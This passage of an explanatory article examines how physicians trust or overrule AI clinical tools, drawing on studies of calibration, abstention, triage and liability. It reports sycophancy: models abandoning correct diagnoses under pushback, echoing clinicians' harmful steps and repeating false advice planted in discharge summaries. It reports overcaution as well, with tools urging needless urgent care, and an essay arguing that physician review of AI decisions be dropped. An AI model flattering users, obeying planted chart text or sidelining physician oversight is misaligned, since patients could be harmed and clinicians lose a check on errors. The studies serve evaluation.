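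The chat transcripts are more informative about undertrust. Only 72 of the 101 physicians sent the supplied chatbot a message. Those who did exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case, and longer conversations didn't lead to better plans. GPT-5.4 often made an appropriate recommendation that the physician left out of the plan. If physicians had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the chatbot's answers, so the physicians must have known useful things that GPT-5.4 had missed.

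This is the closest evidence on how a generalist treats good written advice about a specialist's question, but a physician who leaves out a recommendation hasn't necessarily rejected it. She may have skimmed past the seventh item in a list, or thought that arranging a follow-up visit was too obvious to write down. The researchers could have separated these explanations by showing each physician the items she omitted and asking why. A physician using such a tool can do something similar by rereading its answer after she finishes her plan and giving a reason for each item she didn't use.

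### Overruling an AI that is usually right

To measure undertrust directly, researchers have to record the clinician's own opinion, the AI's answer and the final decision. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* did so in 2026 with an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture of the eardrum to a category. The classifier is a very different product from an AI reference tool, and it gave no explanation, citations or indication of how likely its answer was to be correct.

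Three otology professors and ten residents at a hospital in Seoul diagnosed 100 images on their own, then diagnosed them again three months later with the AI's answer in view. The AI got the main diagnosis right for 95 of the 100 images. Its answer differed from the clinician's first diagnosis in 499 of the 1,300 assessments.

| What the clinician did when the AI disagreed | Assessments | Final diagnosis right |
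|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's diagnosis | 395 | 379 (95.9%) |
| Rejected the AI's diagnosis | 104 | 33 (31.7%) |

The clinicians were better at deciding when to overrule the AI than the table suggests. Because every clinician saw all 100 images, we can estimate from the published counts that the AI was right in about 445 of these disagreements and wrong in about 54. The clinicians rejected roughly 15% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, so they could often tell the two apart. Most of their rejections were still mistakes because the AI was right about eight times as often as it was wrong in these disagreements.

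The physicians would have been right about 445 times instead of 412 if they had accepted every AI answer that contradicted their own. Junior residents were right least often when they rejected the AI, in 8 of 48 cases, compared with 11 of 26 for professors and 14 of 30 for senior residents.

The study's design may have exaggerated or understated undertrust. The researchers kept only images that two specialists had labelled the same way, which probably removed difficult cases where overruling the AI would have made more sense. Some apparent rejections may also have been ordinary inconsistency. In 33 assessments, clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI agreed with, which suggests that their opinions had shifted in three months.

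### The argument that physician review lowers accuracy

In August 2026, *JAMA* published an essay that drew a radical conclusion from results like these. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argue as follows:

1. AI alone already matches or outperforms physicians at taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease.
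2. When AI alone is consistently better than a person alone, it is also better than the two working together.
3. Physicians are unreliable judges of when to overrule AI, because experts tend to distrust algorithms and because relying on AI erodes their skills.
4. Physician review will therefore probably make AI's decisions worse as AI improves.

They expect AI to be ready to work without a physician in some medical tasks, perhaps many, by 2030.

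The evidence that AI outperforms physicians is extensive, but it comes mostly from artificial tests. It includes results on hard diagnostic cases and 159 simulated consultations in which Google's AMIE system recommended appropriate treatment 90% of the time, compared with 37% for primary care physicians, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). In one of the few trials with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI and in more than 56 days with standard care, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Adjusting insulin is a narrow task, and frequent blood sugar readings make it possible to correct mistakes, so the result is little evidence of how well AI handles open-ended questions.

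Emanuel and colleagues are also inconsistent in how they treat studies of old models. They reasonably dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But they rely on the 2024 trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and GPT-4 alone scored 92%, which is open to the same objection.

The essay's claim about people and AI working together is based mainly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining the two improved results when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians.

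By contrast, a study described in UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* found that combining diagnoses from physicians and language models was more accurate than using either alone. Zöller, Berger and colleagues took more than 2,000 vignettes with about 40,000 lists of diagnoses from physicians and gave the same cases to five models. They combined the answers by a fixed method, so no physician had to decide whether to believe the AI. Physicians evidently know things that would improve an AI's answer, as they did in Wu's study, but they lose much of the benefit when they decide for themselves which advice to follow.

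The claim that physicians distrust AI advice is weaker. About 75% of studies have found algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among experts. But in the experiments on wrong advice, physicians followed the advice about as often whether they thought it came from an AI or a colleague. If aversion were strong among physicians generally, they should have followed it less often when they thought it came from an AI.

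Physicians' review of AI advice can lower accuracy even when they have no special dislike of algorithms. In an interview with Southwick (2026), Ezekiel Emanuel gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, and says that physicians who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. A calculation shows when he is right. Suppose a physician corrects 60% of the AI's errors, about the rate in the ear study's disagreements, and gets a wrong answer whenever she rejects a right one.

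| AI's accuracy | Errors she corrects per 1,000 answers | Review lowers accuracy if she rejects more than this share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90 | 10.6% |
| 95% | 30 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 0.06% |

In the ear study, the AI was 95% accurate, and the clinicians rejected about 8% of all its right answers, including some that had matched their own first diagnosis. Their final accuracy was 90%, much higher than they had achieved unaided, but their review made the results worse than the AI's alone, as expected from the table.

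A physician's review that lowers accuracy can still protect patients if it stops the most harmful errors. The calculation also assumes that the physician knows nothing about the patient that the AI doesn't, which the essay's critics dispute.

Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and he considers it entirely possible that physicians will override AI and worsen outcomes. The American Medical Association takes the opposite view. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language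 model to treat them. That is a fair question about what patients prefer, but it doesn't address whether a physician or a model would make fewer mistakes.

### What physicians learn from the patient

The facts in a vignette have already been selected and checked, but a real patient's chart can be wrong. Suppose a chart lists a penicillin allergy, so the tool recommends a weaker antibiotic. When the physician asks about the allergy, the patient says that penicillin once gave him a mild stomach upset. She is right to reject the recommendation, although it was correct given the chart. In a vignette, the allergy would be real, and a grader would count her decision as an error.

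A reader commenting on Prasad's post makes this argument in general terms. When someone has already made sure that a case is complete and accurate, a physician has nothing to correct, so an experiment on such cases can't show how much her review would help in a clinic. The reader cites a test on the records of 2,400 real patients in which language models did much worse when they had to gather the information themselves. Southwick reports a similar objection from the cardiologist Eric Topol, who said that the essay's studies were not based on real-world medicine and that its claim "remains unproven".

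Some evidence suggests that AI's advantage narrows as physicians learn more about a patient. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a blog post by allenlimd, discusses an experiment with real emergency department cases. The AI's advantage was largest at triage, when little was known about the patient, and shrank as information accumulated. allenlimd adds that no real decision depends on the list of diagnoses at triage alone, because physicians go on to examine the patient, order tests and see how treatment works. However, the experiment included only 76 cases, and the advantage could also have shrunk because the later, better-documented cases were easy for everyone.

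Improving clinicians' documented decisions may not make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* cites a randomized trial covering about 9,700 primary care visits in Kenya. An AI system improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but did not reduce treatment failure. One possible reason is undertrust, since clinicians may have ignored useful advice. Another is that many primary care patients recover regardless of the treatment plan. The trial tested AI as an assistant, so it can't show how AI would do alone.

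Even with complete facts, the right decision can depend on what a patient wants and can manage. The management trial's researchers give the example of a 2 cm lung nodule found by chance in a hospital patient:

- If he is unlikely to return, an immediate biopsy may be best.
- If the clinic can reliably arrange follow-up, the biopsy can wait for an outpatient appointment.
- If he is reluctant to have an invasive procedure, a PET scan, which shows how active the tissue is, may come first.
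- If he has a short life expectancy, repeated scans may be enough.

A physician who declines a biopsy the AI tool recommends may be using judgement that a scoring sheet can't measure. Parsons and Rodman, two physicians writing in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, argue that this judgement must remain a physician's job however accurate AI becomes, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

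Robert Wachter, whose book *A Giant Leap* the *JAMA* essay criticizes, agrees in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) that AI will eventually learn to make sense of a messy real case. But he disagrees with the conclusion the essay draws from this. He thinks the essay neglects what physicians offer besides diagnosing and choosing treatment, and he thinks patients will continue to value those other contributions.

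These replies are convincing when the physician's objection to the tool's answer is about the patient, but much less so when it is about medicine. A generalist with a question outside her field usually has more information than the tool about the patient, but less about the disease. She is probably right to reject an answer because the patient can't swallow tablets, but probably wrong to reject one because the recommended drug sounds unfamiliar.

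A physician who doubts the tool's advice should try to name the fact that makes it unsuitable. If she can, she should give the tool that fact and ask again, since the new answer may be better than both her plan and the first answer. If she can't, she should read the cited source before overruling the tool, and call a specialist if she still disagrees and a mistake could do serious harm. Researchers have not tested this rule, but it would let her use what she knows about the patient without relying on vague distrust.

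### What colleagues and patients think

A physician may also avoid AI because of how it makes her look. In a Johns Hopkins University experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, 276 practising clinicians each read one of three descriptions of a physician and rated the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7.

| How the physician made decisions | Mean rating of clinical skill |
|---|---|
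| Without generative AI | 5.93 |
| With generative AI to verify the physician's own decision | 4.99 |
| With generative AI as the main tool | 3.79 |

The clinicians also rated the AI users as less competent overall, even though they acknowledged that AI can help make decisions more accurate. Ratings fell less than half as much for physicians who used AI as a check as for those who relied on it, which is another reason to form a view before opening the tool.

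Members of the public react similarly. In a 2025 experiment published in *JAMA Network Open*, psychologists at the University of Würzburg showed US adults advertisements for family doctors. When the advertisement mentioned AI, people rated the doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, and were less willing to make an appointment, even if the doctor used AI only for administrative work. The differences were small, and participants knew nothing about the doctor beyond the advertisement. Patients who have trusted their physician for ten years may not mind seeing the physician look something up.

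Neither experiment measured whether fear of such judgements makes physicians reject right advice. This fear could most easily have that effect when others are watching. A resident on a ward round might defend her own diagnosis rather than admit that a chatbot changed her mind, while a physician alone in her office can accept the same correction without anyone knowing. The resident might also follow the advice but hide its source, in which case the penalty would lead to secrecy rather than undertrust. Secrecy has its own drawback, because a specialist who doesn't know she consulted a tool can't warn her about its weaknesses.

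Physicians may also expect more blame for an error they made with AI. Emanuel told Southwick that people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine. A physician who believes this may see rejecting the tool's answer as safer for herself, even when accepting it would be better for the patient.

The penalty has not stopped physicians from using AI. In a March 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, 81% said they used it in their work. They seem more cautious about what they use it for. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that among the AI users in the survey, 39% used it to summarize research or standards of care, 30% for treatment plans, and only 17% to help with diagnoses. Distrust could explain the low figure for diagnosis, but physicians also ask OpenEvidence about diagnosis less often than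 about treatment, perhaps because they have fewer questions about it.

Some physicians report in surveys that they doubt the accuracy of AI tools. These doubts probably do more to keep them from opening a tool than to make them reject advice they have already read.

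## How the tool should signal doubt and recommend a specialist

An AI reference tool can reduce both overtrust and undertrust by showing the physician which of its answers are doubtful. It can give a confidence level, request missing facts, withhold an answer or recommend a specialist. It can also do any of these too often. A tool that marks every answer as doubtful is no more useful than one that marks none, because the physician still can't tell which answers are doubtful.

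### Stating a level of confidence

To test a model's calibration, researchers sort its answers into bands by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with that band's accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). The gaps are 10 points and 0, so the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points.

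A model can have a small calibration error and still not help the physician pick out the wrong answers, so a second measure is how often the model is both wrong and highly confident. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to five models, using 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The table shows four of the models, and its last column is calculated from the published figures.

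| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Wrong with confidence above 80%, share of all questions | Share of wrong answers given with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 3.4% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 18.0% | 83% |
| LLaMA-3 (8B) | 75.0% | 90.8% | 22.2% | 89% |
| Mistral (7B) | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.8% | 99% |

GPT-5 was only slightly more accurate than GPT-4o, but its confidence was a much better guide to whether its answers were right. A physician who accepted only the answers GPT-5 rated above 80% would have accepted a wrong answer on 3.4% of the questions, compared with 17.2% if she had accepted them all. The usefulness of that cutoff depends on how many right answers she would also have set aside.

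The researchers also added warnings to the questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be missing. Even the strongest warning lowered GPT-5's average confidence by only about one point, which they interpret as a failure to register uncertainty. This interpretation seems too harsh. The warnings removed nothing from the questions and accuracy stayed about the same, so a well-calibrated model's confidence would also have changed little.

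These results come from exam questions, the study didn't include OpenEvidence, and even GPT-5 is now more than a year old. A single percentage also suits a multiple-choice question better than a treatment plan, in which the drug may be right and the dose wrong. For a plan, it would be more useful to attach the doubt to a particular claim, such as "the dose for patients on dialysis is based on one small study".

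### Asking for missing facts

A good tool asks the physician for a missing fact only when that fact could change the answer, to avoid needless delay. If a question about the 82-year-old man who needs apixaban leaves out his weight, the tool should ask for it.

OpenAI's HealthBench tests this behaviour with scoring rules that physicians wrote for each conversation. Each rule is worth between −10 and +10 points. An AI grader decides which rules a reply meets, adds up the points and divides by the highest total possible. For a question about apixaban that gives only the man's age and diagnosis, the rules might look like this (the points are invented):

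| Rule | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks for his weight, or explains how it affects the dose | +8 |
| Asks for his creatinine, or explains how it affects the dose | +8 |
| States the usual dose | +4 |
| Recommends 5 mg without any condition | −6 |

A reply of "5 mg twice a day" gets 4 − 6 = −2 points out of 20. A reply that states the usual dose and asks for his weight but not his creatinine gets 12 out of 20, or 60%.

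HealthBench scores advice to seek care in the same way. Replies can earn points for urging immediate care when a conversation describes a clear emergency, and for raising the deciding fact when whether it is an emergency depends on one. They can lose points for needless alarm when there is no emergency. Because many of the conversations involve laypeople, a high score doesn't show that a tool can correctly advise a physician on when to phone a cardiologist.

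The scoring also gives credit for a sensible question whether or not the user could answer it. A generalist with a patient waiting may ignore a list of six questions. A tool connected to the patient's record could check the record first, then ask only for facts that are missing or out of date.

### Withholding an answer

Withholding an answer helps when the answer would probably have been wrong. Otherwise it deprives the physician of a right answer, so a fair test has to count both the wrong answers the tool gives and the right ones it withholds.

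In a second experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the right answer from each question and added the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose that option 38.2% of the time and GPT-5 19.2%. But GPT-5 showed more doubt in its confidence ratings. Its average confidence fell to 69%, and it gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o.

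The added option, "insufficient information", also described the problem poorly, because the questions still contained all their clinical details and lacked only the right choice. A model that had worked out the diagnosis could reasonably have rejected that option as false. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how often these models would answer when a patient's details really are too sparse.

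*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that giving models an explicit option not to answer made them withhold answers more appropriately, while larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little. A physician can offer the same option by adding "say so if the evidence doesn't settle this" to her question, though the study used multiple-choice questions, not requests like hers.

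The best-known example of withholding in practice is the system that K Health, a US technology company, built for Cedars-Sinai's virtual urgent care clinic. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, published a study of it in 2025. It isn't a chatbot like OpenEvidence but a set of prediction models combined with rules from guidelines. It works as follows:

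1. The system interviews the patient by chat, asking about 25 questions in five minutes, and reads the patient's record.
2. It ranks possible diagnoses and estimates the probability that the patient needs an emergency department.
3. If that probability is clearly low or clearly high, the physician can see the system's diagnoses and its recommended drugs, tests and referrals.
4. If the probability is in between, the system suggests only that the physician consider an emergency referral, and withholds everything else.
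5. The patient has a video visit with a physician in either case.

"Low confidence" therefore has a narrow meaning here. The system might be quite unsure whether a cough is asthma or bronchitis and still show its recommendations, provided it is sure that the patient doesn't need an emergency department. Caution about emergencies is sensible, since a wrong decision there can do the most harm, but it doesn't protect the physician from other doubtful advice.

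The system withheld its recommendations in 133 of 639 visits with complete records, or 21%. The comparison with physicians described earlier covers 461 of the remaining visits. Reviewers read 284 of these, including all 199 in which the AI and the physician differed, and the researchers weighted the ratings to represent all 461. By this estimate, 2.8% of the AI's recommendations were potentially harmful, compared with 4.6% of the physicians' decisions, but the difference could be due to chance.

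Nobody rated what the system would have recommended in the 133 visits where it withheld its recommendations, so the study can't show that withholding removed bad advice. If only half of those recommendations had been optimal, including them would have lowered the AI's overall share of optimal recommendations from 77% to 71%. The study also can't show how withholding affects physicians' trust, because physicians had to scroll down to see the recommendations and nobody recorded whether they did. K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped review the cases.

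A simpler approach is to refuse certain topics. *Aletheia* (2026) describes an offline diagnostic tool for clinics with few resources. Before a question reaches the language model, ordinary program code checks it for signs of both a request and a hazard, and blocks questions about drug doses and prescriptions. The code made no mistakes on 21 test questions, though a sample that small is compatible with an error rate above 10%. Developers can test such a rule more easily than an instruction to the model. Blocking these questions makes sense for a small model that might invent a newborn's dose, but it would remove much of what a generalist uses OpenEvidence for.

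### Agreeing with a mistaken physician

A tool can also fail to signal doubt because its output repeats the physician's opinion. In the American trial described earlier, the AI's supposedly independent list often contained the physician's own diagnoses. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this further with 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models.

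Each model first analysed the case alone, then received it again with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis. When the reasoning omitted the right diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. Good reasoning raised the average rate by 20.4 points, partly because a model could repeat the right diagnosis from the clinician's list.

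The misleading reasoning also included harmful next steps. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs, but only 5.3% in more than half the runs. A developer could therefore run each question several times and keep only the recommendations that recur. In the experiment, this filter kept about 73% of the helpful steps.

A simpler option is for physicians to put a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" before their opinion. When Lopez and colleagues tried this with three models, it reversed the loss in correct diagnoses, and the models repeated harmful steps much less consistently. It didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. A physician can avoid the problem by leaving her opinion out of the first question, but the statement could help when she wants comments on a plan she has already made.

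The researchers also argued with the models, defending the right diagnosis when a model was wrong and a plausible alternative when it was right.

| Model | Switched to the right diagnosis after starting wrong | Switched to the wrong diagnosis after starting right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, reasoning on | 26–28% | 6–7% |

When a physician persuaded GPT-4o to change its diagnosis, the change was almost no evidence that she was right. GPT-5 with reasoning changed its diagnosis about four times as often when she was right as when she was wrong, so a change was evidence that she was right. But it also kept nearly three-quarters of its wrong diagnoses.

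When challenged, the same model can keep its answer far more often on one kind of question than on another. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) challenged ten models four times in a row, starting with mild confusion and ending with open scepticism. GPT-5 kept its answer in 83% of diagnostic cases but in only 17% of yes/no/maybe questions about research findings. On the research questions, it changed 88% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. However, a move from "yes" to "maybe" counted as a change, and that may sometimes be an honest way to express doubt.

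The mistaken premise may come from a document instead of the physician. In an experiment described in HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), researchers planted one false recommendation in each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries. One was that a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk. Nine widely used models often repeated such advice. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), models received false medical evidence, and none of the 1,600 replies checked was a refusal. These results matter for any tool that reads a patient's chart, because a wrong entry can stay there for years. A good tool would point out that the chart and the literature conflict, and let the physician find out which is wrong.

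Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* reports on a 2025 study in which older models consistently complied with illogical medical requests, although they had the information needed to object. Further training on such requests improved their responses.

### Recommending a specialist

A useful recommendation specifies whom the physician should call, how soon and why, as in "Phone a haematologist today, because the platelet count has halved since he started heparin." Advice to "consider specialist input if clinically indicated" doesn't help her decide whether to call one.

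The most closely related test of OpenEvidence is about how soon a patient needs care. Jia and colleagues used cases from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which were written to test OpenAI's health product for the public. Each of the 30 scenarios has two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that adds findings such as laboratory results. Ramaswamy's team also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had played down or exaggerated the symptoms, which produced 960 prompts in total. The possible answers were to stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to an emergency department now.

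| | OpenEvidence | ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies given too little urgency | 12.5% | 51.6% |
| Stay-at-home cases given too much urgency | 68.0% | 64.8% |

OpenEvidence missed far fewer emergencies than ChatGPT Health, with about the same rate of needless caution. It missed 25% of emergencies when the case description left out objective findings and none when it included them. Including findings also reduced its overcaution in stay-at-home cases from 78.7% to 57.8%. Misleading remarks from friends or family didn't detectably change its advice, although they had shifted ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline cases. OpenEvidence declined to choose a level of urgency in 65 of the 960 responses (6.8%). This was reasonable, because all 65 were for non-urgent cases without objective findings.

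The emergency figures come from only four vignettes, covering an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). For OpenEvidence, 12.5% means 8 of 64 responses. The answer format also affects the results. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the original cases to six newer general models. The models gave too little urgency in 17% of emergency responses under the original instructions, but in 50% when they answered patient-style messages in free text. All those free-text answers advised same-day care, which was counted as 24–48 hours on the scale. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient was asked to check or report, which can't be credited in a single-turn test.

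The vignettes are also written as if by patients, and none is about whether a generalist should consult a specialist. The test shows that OpenEvidence tends to be cautious, but not how often it would advise a physician to make a needless referral.

This kind of caution has a downside. Suppose a physician asks 100 questions, 20 of which need a specialist. The table compares three hypothetical tools. The second gives needless advice at about the same rate as OpenEvidence was overcautious in the stay-at-home cases.

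| Tool | Advises a specialist when needed | Advises a specialist when not needed | Share of its advised consultations that are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always advises one | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 20% |
| Very cautious | 20 of 20 | 54 of 80 | 27% |
| Selective | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 69% |

The first tool gives the physician no information about when to refer. With the second, advice to call raises the chance that a specialist is needed only from 20% to 27%. The absence of that advice is more informative, because she can safely manage all 26 questions for which the tool doesn't advise a call. The selective tool avoids 46 needless consultations but misses 2 necessary ones, so it is the better choice unless a miss does more than 23 times as much harm as a needless consultation. With the harms assumed earlier, that favours the cautious tool for a blood thinner in pregnancy and the selective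 one for an eczema cream. A good tool would therefore be more cautious when a miss would do more harm. Physicians who receive needless advice every day may also stop reading it and miss the advice they need.

Programs that advise patients have also long tended to overstate urgency. *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers*, a 2023 review, found this tendency in five of the nine studies that examined it, and suggested safety and product liability as likely reasons. More recent tools in primary care seem less extreme. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found too much urgency in 8% to 29% of assessments and too little in 2% to 17%. Those percentages mostly cover all kinds of patients, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenEvidence's 68%, which covers only people who could have stayed at home.

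In the K Health study, the AI was less likely than physicians to fail to refer patients for an in-person visit. Reviewers explained why either the AI or the physician did better in 111 visits where their ratings differed and at least one had made an inadequate or potentially harmful decision. They attributed the difference to the physician's failure to refer in 15.2% of these visits, the AI's failure to refer in 5.9%, and the AI's needless emergency referrals in 8.0%.

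A model may also fail to flag that a suitable treatment needs a specialist's review. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) asked GPT-4o to label cancer treatments as supported, unsupported or partially supported. "Partially supported" meant that the treatment suited the tumour but needed an oncologist's review, for instance because the patient was frail. In one configuration, GPT-4o failed to give this label in 59 of 60 such cases. The paper calls this over-refusal, but its measure also counts treatments that GPT-4o labelled supported. That is the opposite mistake, because the physician would not be advised to involve an oncologist.

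Even a benchmark that penalizes both missed and needless referrals can unfairly mark down safe answers. The *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, from the clinical software company Cortico, tests whether models flag the right patients among 900 synthetic ones, 260 of whom have harmless conditions. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* compares the benchmark's scoring with a separate reference judgement. The two agreed on 74% of the cases where the reference judgement was conclusive. The strongest models lost most of their points on answers that were safe according to the reference, such as flagging a possible tear in the aorta in a patient with tearing chest pain. Training a tool to score well on such a test could make it less careful than a sensible physician would want.

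### Advertising and trust in the tool

Physicians can rely on a tool's warnings only if commercial interests don't influence those warnings. Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* describes OpenEvidence as funded by advertising and venture capital, and OpenEvidence maintains that advertisers cannot influence its answers.

The accuracy and triage tests described here can't show whether that is true, because they didn't compare answers about advertised and unadvertised drugs. An outside team could ask the same treatment questions before and during an advertising campaign and count how often the answers recommend the advertised drug. Some answers would change anyway as new trials appear, so the team would also need to track recommendations for similar drugs that had no campaign.

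An ad could influence what a physician prescribes even if it doesn't change the tool's answer. To test this, researchers could show physicians the same answer after an ad for one of the drugs it compares, an unrelated ad or no ad, then record which drug they choose and how much they trust the answer. The physicians in Feng and colleagues' study preferred OpenEvidence, but they rated answers that the researchers had collected through a programming interface, so their preference is weak evidence of how much they would trust a page that had just shown them a drug ad.

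Advertising could also affect referral advice. A company that sells ads alongside searches earns more when physicians keep searching, which gives it a reason to delay recommending a colleague. OpenEvidence showed no sign of this in the triage test, where it was cautious, but that test measured how urgently patients needed care, not whether a physician should consult a specialist. A better test would give the tool real questions that generalists had sent to specialists, and count how often it recommends a consultation when the specialist thought one was necessary and when the specialist did not.

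## Legal responsibility for relying on AI or on a colleague

In the United States, a patient who sues a physician for malpractice generally has to prove that the physician owed him a duty of care, that she breached it by falling below the standard of a reasonably careful physician, and that the breach caused his injury. The treating physician owes this duty no matter who advises her. Whether the adviser owes it too depends on the kind of advice.

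| Source of the advice | Does the adviser owe the patient a duty of care? |
|---|---|
| Referral | Yes |
| E-consult | Probably, because the specialist answers from the patient's own record |
| Curbside consultation | Usually not, though states differ |
| AI reference tool | No; the treating physician answers for the decision |

A patient might also sue the company that makes an AI tool, but that wouldn't excuse a physician who had been careless.

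### What a colleague owes the patient

In most of the country, a colleague who gives informal advice has no legal relationship with the patient and so can't be liable for malpractice, according to *Curbside Consults in Clinical Medicine* (2021). The best-known limit on this protection comes from the Minnesota Supreme Court's decision in *Warren v. Dinter* (2019).

In August 2014, Susan Warren, aged 54, came to a clinic in Hibbing, Minnesota, with abdominal pain, fever and chills. Sherry Simon, a nurse practitioner, found a very high white cell count, suspected an infection and phoned the local hospital to have her admitted. The hospital assigned the call at random to Richard Dinter, a hospitalist, and they spoke for about ten minutes. By Simon's account, he said that diabetes probably explained the results and that Warren didn't need a hospital bed. A physician at Simon's own clinic agreed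 that diabetes could raise the white cell count. Simon sent Warren home, where her son found her dead of sepsis three days later.

The lower courts dismissed the son's case because Dinter had no physician-patient relationship with Warren. The Minnesota Supreme Court reversed them, holding that a physician owes a duty to anyone who will foreseeably rely on his professional acts and be harmed if he is careless. The court acknowledged that most states follow a different rule, but cited similar decisions from Arizona, Iowa, Oregon and South Carolina. It left the question of whether Dinter had been careless for a trial.

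The court also said that its decision was not about curbside consultations. Simon was following the hospital's admissions procedure, and according to her evidence, Dinter used his power to refuse a patient the only hospital bed in town. Asking a colleague to admit a patient is asking for a decision, unlike asking what he thinks of her white count. A physician who makes such a decision may owe the patient a duty even if he never meets her.

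The dissenting judges stressed how little Dinter knew. He couldn't open Warren's records, and Simon had told him that the examination was essentially normal and probably hadn't mentioned the bloated abdomen. They thought he could not have foreseen that Simon would give up on other ways to get Warren a hospital bed, such as through the emergency department. Miller (2020), in *Torts*, argues that such a broad standard could end curbside consultations. According to AMA's *More physicians being sued by patients they've never treated*, the lower appeals court also feared that physicians might refuse to take the calls if informal advice could lead to a lawsuit. That fear is reasonable in Minnesota, where a specialist who gives firm advice by phone can often foresee that the caller will follow it.

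An e-consultant has less reason to expect protection from liability, because a specialist can owe a duty to a patient without seeing them. The Minnesota Supreme Court cited a 1992 case in which a state appeals court found a physician-patient relationship even though the consulting neurologists had not seen the patient.

Consulting a colleague doesn't release a clinician from legal responsibility. Simon testified that two physicians had changed her mind, but Warren's son also sued Simon's employer, which settled.

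### When the advice comes from an AI tool

A physician who follows an AI tool has no second professional to share the duty. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) quotes Richard Anderson, head of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, on this risk. If a physician follows an AI recommendation that departs from the standard of care and the patient does badly, Anderson says, "by definition, the doctor has violated the standard of care". Nobody sues if the patient does well, and Anderson expects this imbalance to slow the adoption of AI.

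He somewhat overstates the danger, because careful physicians often treat the same condition in different ways, and the law accepts more than one of them. A physician who followed an unusual recommendation could still call an expert to testify that other careful physicians would have done the same. But she would need to justify her decision with more than the tool's answer, so she has a legal reason to open the source.

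### The FDA's condition that physicians can check the basis

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes decision-support software that meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them:

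1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace of an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

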